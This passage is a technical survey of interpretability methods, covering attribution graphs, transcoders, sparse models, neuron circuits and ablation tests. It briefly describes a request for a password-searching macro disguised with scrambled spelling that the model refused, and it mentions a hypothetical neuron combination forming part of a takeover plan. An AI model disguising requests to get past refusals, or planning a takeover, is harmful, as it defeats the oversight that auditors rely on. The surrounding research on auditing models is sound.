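The weight sums all routes from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, except those that pass through other features. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3.0 from features for Texas, 2.0 from features for capitals and 0.5 from an error correction. Its input is 5.5, and the Texas features account for a little over half. These sums are exact for the local replacement model, whereas attribution patching only estimates such effects. The original model may still respond differently when something changes.

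The nodes are active features, the prompt's tokens, the likely output tokens and the error corrections. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so anyone tracing the computation backwards has to stop when they reach one.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The program takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales them so that every node's incoming edges add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of edges, A² gives the strength of all two-step routes, A³ of all three-step routes, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

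B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges.

A researcher then looks at examples of text that activate each feature, labels the features, and groups those with the same role into "supernodes". For instance, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but they form one group because only the word's first letter matters here. The grouping depends on the prompt and the researcher's judgement.

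### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first identifying the state, or it could have memorised an association between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both in the attribution graph. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas.

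The researchers settled on their labels and groups before running any interventions on the original model. To inhibit a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for "capital" weakened the features that promote naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited the features that promote naming a capital, the model continued with words that weren't capitals.

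They then built a graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and took the California features from it. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is much better evidence than the inhibition, because damaging a model can change its answer in many ways but is unlikely to produce the one capital that the hypothesis predicts. The swap shows that the model can use the state to find the capital, but not how much of the original answer came through the state and how much through the shortcut.

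In their interventions, Lindsey and colleagues fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as a switch to "Sacramento".

Other case studies revealed steps that would have been hard to guess, such as planning a rhyme before writing the line. Asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there led the model to write a different line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. However, the researchers found planning features in only about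 half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

For 36 + 59, the graph had one route for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which didn't match the computation in the graph.

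### How closely the substitute follows the model

Ameisen and colleagues measured the quality of their graphs in several ways, using the 18-layer model. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that they could trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens. The rest starts at error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit. It is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, averaged over the graph with more weight on influential nodes. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

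| Transcoder (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The per-layer graph explains each step almost as well as the cross-layer graph but loses far more over the whole path from input to output. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, 2.3 steps keep roughly 60% (0.8^2.3), while 3.7 steps at 78% each keep about 40%. These figures are close to the reported replacement scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. Most of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage therefore seems to come from shorter paths.

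Shorter paths can also misrepresent the model. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and features for the two places then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph has shorter paths but doesn't show this reinforcement. If it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is less accurate than the per-layer graph here.

Both scores describe the graph alone. To compare graphs with the original model, the researchers ablated each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how much the downstream features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked the effects perfectly and 0 that it ranked them no better than chance. This is encouraging, but some of the agreement may come from direct effects, for which the intervention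 method nearly guarantees agreement when attention is fixed.

A more demanding test made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity between the effects (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was about 0.8, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. In later layers, the direction of the replacement model's effects became gradually less accurate, and their size could be badly wrong. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction, even though they reconstructed activations better. Attention was fixed in both models, so the test couldn't detect further disagreement caused by changes in where heads attend.

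A claim about one feature's effect on the next layer therefore has better support than a claim about a long chain of effects. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this drift seems to conflict with the successful interventions in their case studies. But those interventions are less demanding tests, because they usually change a whole group of features at the layer where the effect is largest and check only whether other groups and the output move in the expected direction.

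### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes.

Attention causes many of the failures, because the method takes each head's attention pattern as given and leaves out how the model computed it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show the key step, which is that the model picked that word because it came after the earlier "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this mechanism, called induction, in much smaller models.

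Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem. When the model has to say whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, the graph traces its answer "B" to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model identifies 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for prompts like these.

Error nodes can also hide the cause of a behaviour. In one example, a user disguises a request for a password-searching macro with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show what activated the refusal features. Such text is unlike most of what the transcoder saw in training. This limitation is serious for auditors, who often need to understand how a model responds to unusual inputs.

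Inactive features are harder to notice because they don't appear in the graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and these are active by default when someone asks it a question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. A graph for a question about Jordan would omit these features, even though the model answers partly because they are inactive. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but this method works only if someone already suspects which comparison to make.

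Many graphs are hard to read because, even after pruning, they often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. More pruning makes them easier to read but removes part of the explanation. For one acronym prompt, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 reduced its completeness from 0.87 to 0.58. Features can also be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A person has to group such features by hand, and the members of a group may change from prompt to prompt.

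### Tracing attention

Anthropic published a partial solution to the attention problem in July 2025. A standard head's attention score for a pair of tokens is xᵀWy, where x and y are the residual stream at the current token and at an earlier one, and W is a fixed matrix. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write both vectors as sums of features, which splits the score into one term for every pair:

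score = sum over all pairs i, j of fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

Here f and g are the feature activations at the two tokens and each d is a feature's direction. With 100 active features at each token, one head's score for one pair of tokens has 10,000 such terms, so the researchers rank them by size.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each attention head contributes to each edge. This is impractical with transcoders because the number of possible paths through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers an edge crosses. They therefore returned to sparse autoencoders and put features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention. However, edges through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt that produced it.

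In the Aunt Sally example, one set of heads first copies information about "Aunt" onto the word "Sally". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the attention calculation of selected heads made the model predict generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of heads to get this effect, and they suspect that other heads compensate when only a few are changed. Similar self-repair also affected the IOI circuit.

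For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the 1945 option. Weakening these features there and adding them to another option shifted the model's choice. How the model computes the features remains unclear, because error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens. The Chinchilla study also did not explain how the model identifies the right answer.

Attribution graphs have also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When the model judges whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads respond if the two concepts fit together and others respond if they clash. Changing the colour features these heads receive from yellow to red flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with yellow.

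These explanations cover the raw score for a pair of tokens. How much attention a head gives a token also depends on the scores of the other tokens, and finding out why those tokens received less attention still takes manual inspection. These explanations have also not become standard. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (February 2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token, and proposed another way to break down the scores. An open software library released a month later still holds attention constant when it computes graphs.

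### Open tools and automatic labels

Other groups soon repeated Anthropic's work using open models. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, collects the results and has contributors from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. The free library Circuit Tracer computes the graphs, and anyone can make them on the website Neuronpedia, where users had generated more than 7,000 by the paper's publication. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the graphs again had a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, alongside shortcuts. Cross-layer transcoders generally beat per-layer ones in GPT-2 and a small Llama model, though not dramatically.

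The same collaboration found that an attribution graph may predict the right answer but give a misleading picture of how the model represents numbers. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain separate features for particular combinations of digits, with no sign of the helix. This may be because training a transcoder to use few features breaks a smooth structure into pieces.

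Reading graphs was also slow. Lindsey and colleagues could often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting some follow-up experiments. Ameisen and colleagues tried grouping features automatically but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini to group the features in a graph. Their program gives the model a short description of each feature and asks it to form groups, add the remaining features, and then merge or discard groups. This cost about $0.05 for a graph with 40–80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585. They compared the automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B. In one test, another model had to use a group's description to pick out a member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 67%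 of the time for human groups and 81–83% for automatic groups of similar size. This test favours the program, which forms its groups from similar descriptions. In a second test, which used real text that activates the features, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

Patel and colleagues also wrote 100 two-step questions about capitals. The program found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two others it missed features that were present, and in the last, the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. This extends the Dallas result to many more prompts, though in a much smaller model. The program did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known mechanism. It also does not use the graph's edges or each feature's layer and position in the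 prompt.

Automatic labelling lets researchers search through graphs without choosing a behaviour first. Patel and colleagues used it to label 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text, which would take a person 1,000 to 2,000 hours by hand at the usual rate. A second language model chose ten for them to read, and they found two interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. They took this as a sign of planning, since the model went on to name a river. The graph is weak evidence for that, because "follow the North" already suggests a river.

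*ADAG* (2026) uses raw neurons as graph nodes and groups them by their attributions. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses fixed rules to group features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. It then swaps features between prompts and compares the effect with that of swapping the same number of random features from the same layers. This control helps rule out the possibility that any equally large disturbance would have changed the answer.

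### Model size and training cost

Claude Opus 4.6 appears to be the most capable production model on which a developer has reported using attribution graphs. The model's February 2026 system card lists the graphs among the interpretability methods that Anthropic tried in its alignment assessment. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' parameter counts, so outsiders can't say how large a model the method has been used on.

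Among open models, the size limit depends on the type of transcoder. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released per-layer transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Researchers have also adapted the method to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model that takes images and text, though human experts still work out the final circuits. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to the image generator FLUX.1[schnell].

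Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute and memory because each feature needs a separate set of output weights for every layer it can affect. With the same number of features in each layer, a model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 output matrices, or 136 for a 16-layer model and 3,240 for an 80-layer model such as Chinchilla. McDougall and colleagues kept the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers by skipping inactive features, but they still had to store all the weights.

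Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost of training for two open models, in hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

The larger model has about four and a half times as many parameters, but training its transcoder takes 18 times as much computation, partly because the transcoder has more features and is trained on more text. These amounts are small for a company that trains frontier models. Storage can be a bigger obstacle for a university group. Saving the activations from every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 1 billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, according to *The Circuits Research Landscape*.

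*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduced an open library that compresses activations to reduce the storage needed to train cross-layer transcoders. The team used it to train a transcoder with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B, using 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours, and compression cut the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. Researchers can reuse a trained transcoder for any number of prompts, but they need to train a new one for each model.

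## Making the parts of a circuit easier to read

Transcoders give a circuit readable parts, but they require training a second network and leave error nodes. Some researchers have tried to avoid the second network by training language models with far fewer connections, going back to studying ordinary neurons, or splitting up a model's weights instead of its activations.

### Training a model with few connections

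In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every channel (dimension) of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe models they trained at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Over the first half of training they reduced the share they kept from all of the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with hundreds of others.

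These were small models trained on Python code. The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quote to close a string. For each task they trained a mask to switch off as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They switched a node off by fixing it at its average activation over the training data. Each node was a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single read from or write to the residual stream, and each edge was one nonzero weight. At the same task loss, circuits in a dense model of similar overall ability were about 16 times as large.

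The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive at either kind of opening quote, and another is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the last token is nearly constant, so the head attends to the opening quote, where the key is large. It copies the type of that quote to the last token, and the model predicts the matching closing quote.

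A second circuit, which determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, allowed a stronger test. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. If this account is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tried such lists on the full, unpruned model, and it made this mistake. Dense models of similar ability did too, so they may count brackets in the same way, though long lists could cause the error for other reasons.

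The drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights make poor use of that hardware. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion by other means. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, and they had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Reading a circuit is also slow. They interpreted three by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

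### Bridges to an existing model

Nobody is likely to deploy a sparse model, so Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside the dense one, with "bridges" between the two before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

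The researchers trained the bridges to translate accurately and to make the predictions of hybrid runs match those of the dense model. In a hybrid run, one model computes the first few layers, a bridge translates the result, and the other model computes the rest. A full test would include every possible mixture of sparse and dense layers, but the researchers trained only on runs that switch models once.

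They then picked a channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quote and measured how its activation differed between single-quoted and double-quoted strings. The bridge translates this difference into a change to the dense model:

change in dense activation = s × (single-quote value − double-quote value) × d

Here d is the direction in the dense model that the bridge assigns to the channel, and s sets the strength of the change, from 0 to 1. On a double-quoted string, this change steeply raised the dense model's probability of a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

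So the bridge can find a direction that the dense model uses, but this does not show that the dense model computes the answer with the same circuit. Both experiments also used models with only four layers. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take less compute than explaining a whole frontier model.

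### Readable but unfaithful

A researcher who repeated the OpenAI work on three simple English tasks also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits, which looked readable. In a forum post, the researcher gave several reasons to doubt that these circuits described what the models were doing.

The most striking case was a nonsense task. In the real version, the model had to continue a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "she" (or "he" after a male name). In the nonsense version, the right answer was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The model had never learned this rule, yet the pruning procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes. Since the procedure can find a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, it can't be trusted to find the right circuit for a real one, although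 it is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit was larger.

Pruning also changed what some parts did. One attention head picked out the name in the sentence in the full model, but attended equally to every token in the pruned circuit. The circuit still worked because its remaining value nodes responded only to names. A node that detected questions in the pruned circuit did not detect them in the full model.

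In a simplified IOI task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The pruning data contained only pairs of opposite gender, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model chose correctly 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on this shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs from different starting points, 77 reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits got almost every same-gender sentence wrong.

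One likely cause is that ablating many nodes at once lets their effects cancel. Suppose a score of 4 is the sum of 4 from node A, 6 from node B and −6 from node C. Ablating B and C together leaves the score at 4, so A looks like a perfect circuit. But B and C both matter a great deal, since ablating B alone would lower the score to −2 and ablating C alone would raise it to 10. A pruning program tries many combinations of nodes and keeps whichever gives a good score, so it will tend to find cancellations like this one.

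Normalisation causes a related problem. Removing most of the nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation step then scales it back up, which amplifies whatever the circuit still contributes. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model made the circuits much larger, but improved their behaviour on same-gender sentences in only one of the two models tested.

These experiments do not directly test OpenAI's circuits. The researcher mostly replaced activations with zero instead of an average. This gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The results are evidence against the pruning procedure, not against sparse training.

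Gao and colleagues had already admitted that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs. The test requires that two activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable, which was true for some tasks but not all. It also requires that any node outside the circuit can take any value it has in ordinary text without changing the result. The researchers checked only the average value, and early results suggested that the full requirement was much harder to meet.

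They defend the use of averages by arguing that pushing a network into an unusual state should hurt its performance far more often than help it. They also show that deleting the circuit from the full model badly damages performance. The first argument is reasonable for an ablation chosen at random, but much weaker for one that a program selected from a huge number because it preserves the score. The deletion test shows that the circuit's nodes matter, but other nodes could matter too. The bracket circuit has better support than either argument provides, because it correctly predicted a mistake by the unpruned model.

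### Going back to neurons

Building circuits from a model's own neurons requires no extra training and leaves no error nodes. Researchers had mostly given up on this because neurons seemed to have several unrelated meanings and to produce very large circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that the circuits were large largely because earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons together when projecting them back into the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before that step. On the verb-agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues had used, this made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

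They closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoder features by changing how they scored each neuron. The new method, RelP, runs the model normally but treats its attention patterns, its normalisation scales and part of each neuron's nonlinear function as constants when computing gradients. It needs one backward pass, while they used 10 for integrated gradients. With RelP, about 200 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

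These circuits contain only MLP neurons and leave attention running, unlike the IOI circuit, which leaves out the MLPs. The faithfulness test ablates all other MLP neurons at once, so cancellation could affect it too. The risk is probably lower than in the OpenAI work, because Arora and colleagues rank each neuron by its estimated effect rather than searching for the combination with the best score. When they repeated the Dallas example in the instruction-tuned version of the model, they found small groups of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by altering them.

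A small circuit is only useful if someone can interpret its neurons. The boldest claim about interpreting neurons came in October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company. Cammarata had helped to establish the view he was now rejecting. He looked at each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and called each side a "pole". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% have no explanation yet.

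Cammarata thinks that many neurons only look as if they mix unrelated concepts. A famous neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he now describes it as a detector of V shapes. In language models, the set of things a neuron detects may grow in small steps during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". The combination looks arbitrary to someone who sees only the trained neuron, because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

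The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on some loose definitions. Someone has to decide how weak an activation can be and still count, and how closely related two uses must be to count as one job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns against treating the figure as precise. When he examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, he found that about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

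In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates that about 70% of them have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500. The model hasn't changed, so the difference must come from better methods, a looser standard, or both.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, but an anonymous OpenAI employee thought people might remember it as "a major moment in scientific history". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose, and several of the examples still looked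 polysemantic to him.

Nanda's other objection matters more for safety. He points out that even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a neuron for pointed objects could still be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. A list of meanings would not reveal this, so an auditor would still need a circuit to show what the neurons do in combination.

### Testing the neuron claims

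In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which examined the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this kind of model, each MLP layer contains many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in those experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that weak activations, where neurons are hardest to interpret, contribute relatively little.

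Tigges and colleagues also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though this test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, the model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron, but only where it fired strongly. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, but the researchers agree that some are genuinely polysemantic.

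The sparsity result looks less impressive in larger models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. As the models in a family get larger, the share falls but the number goes up:

| Dense model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
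| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share drops from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. The same study points out that Goodfire's ablations left out one expert, which processes every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

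These figures don't contradict the 200-neuron circuits. Arora and colleagues asked which neurons make the model prefer a singular verb to a plural one, while inneratom-ai asked how many neurons the model needs to make its usual predictions about every possible next token. An auditor with a narrow question may need only the smaller number, but anyone hoping to rule out unexpected behaviour needs something closer to the larger one.

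Other evidence suggests that neurons are easier to understand from their outputs than from what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John" in two prompts with little in common, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Individual facts were still spread over many neurons, so making the model forget a fact usually meant changing many neurons.

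In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons for safety tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. When labels are available, a classifier may therefore be the better tool, but an auditor can use readable neurons without deciding in advance what to look for.

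### Splitting the weights

Neurons are parts of MLPs, so they don't help with attention. Parameter decomposition can in principle handle both, because it works on the weights. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, treat it as a separate family from autoencoders and transcoders. Its starting point is that a weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simpler ones:

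W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

In the simplest case, each component detects one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, so the method looks for one in which the model needs only a few components on any given input. For example, a component that stores a fact about Paris should be removable when the text is about cooking.

To find such a split, one version of the method gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. During training it multiplies the component by

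m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the component always stays at full strength. If g is 0, its strength could be anything from zero to full. Training tries to keep the model's output the same whatever the random numbers are, while making the importances as small as possible.

The random numbers prevent the cancellation described earlier. If B and C both had an importance of 0, some training runs would remove most of B but little of C, and the score would change, so the method would have to give them a higher importance. Some researchers go further and let an adversary choose what to remove. The adversary must make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, because one that could adapt to each input might exploit noise to break even a correct explanation.

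If the components produced by parameter decomposition add up to the original weights, the explanation concerns the model itself rather than a substitute. But researchers have to train a decomposition for each model, as with transcoders, and they have yet to show that the method is useful on large models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that researchers will use parameter decomposition for attention and study MLPs more directly.

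A better choice of parts does not guarantee a faithful circuit either. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition reports similar cancellations when pruning graphs that use these components to represent a language model's computation. The researcher recommends testing a circuit by ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside it, instead of ablating them all at once.

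## Testing a circuit hypothesis by intervention

However a researcher arrives at a circuit, the evidence for it comes from changing activations and measuring the effect on the output. The tests range from a single faithfulness score to a mathematical proof. Stronger tests check more of the hypothesis but take more computation, and researchers have so far applied the strongest only to very small models.

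### Choices inside every test

Even the simplest test, ablating everything outside the circuit, involves several decisions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven published studies and found that no two had made all the same decisions.

Ablating an activation requires choosing a value to replace it. Zero is simple but arbitrary. If a head's activation is always near 10, setting it to 0 is a large change, and later layers may never have received such an input in training. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across a set of prompts and removes what varies. But the mean may be a value the head never produces, as when a head outputs 1 for one answer and −1 for the other. Resample ablation uses the activation from another input, which is always a realistic value but carries information about that input. On a task with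 three possible sports, for example, mean-ablating the whole of Pythia-2.8B left its accuracy at identifying an athlete's sport at chance, about a third. Resampling from an athlete in a different sport reduced accuracy to 0%, because the new activations carried information about the wrong sport.

The choice of replacement also affects which parts belong in the circuit. In one of the compiled Tracr models, an edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. Conmy and colleagues scored searches based on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, which is why ACDC seemed to do badly. When Miller and colleagues scored the searches against the resampling circuit instead, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

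The choice of contrast input matters just as much. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it continued with another number 88.1% of the time. This rate fell to 26.9% when they corrupted the input to all the attention heads with random noise, but stayed at 88.1% when they used activations from a prompt with a different number. The other prompt changed only which number the token was, while the noise also removed the information that it was a number.

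A researcher also has to choose whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes what every later part receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what just one part receives. Finally, the researcher has to choose how to turn the outputs into a score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 3 / 2.25, or 133%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (100% + 400%) / 2, or 250%.

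Miller and colleagues varied these choices on the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had scored it at 87% using mean ablation of nodes, with the circuit's heads active only at specified token positions. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges. Ablating at every token position, without treating the circuit's own positions separately, also lowered scores. Some combinations scored above 100%, and others scored below 0%. A negative score means that the circuit preferred the wrong name. Using more prompts to compute the mean raised scores.

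Some of these choices have a right answer. If the hypothesis specifies edges and token positions, the test should ablate edges and treat token positions separately. The IOI hypothesis specifies both, and when the circuit was tested this way, its median score was well over 100%. Other choices depend on the research question. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit is meant to include whatever makes the model output a name, whereas mean ablation takes that part as given. The 87% is therefore the circuit's score on one particular test, and it can be compared only with other circuits' scores on the same test.

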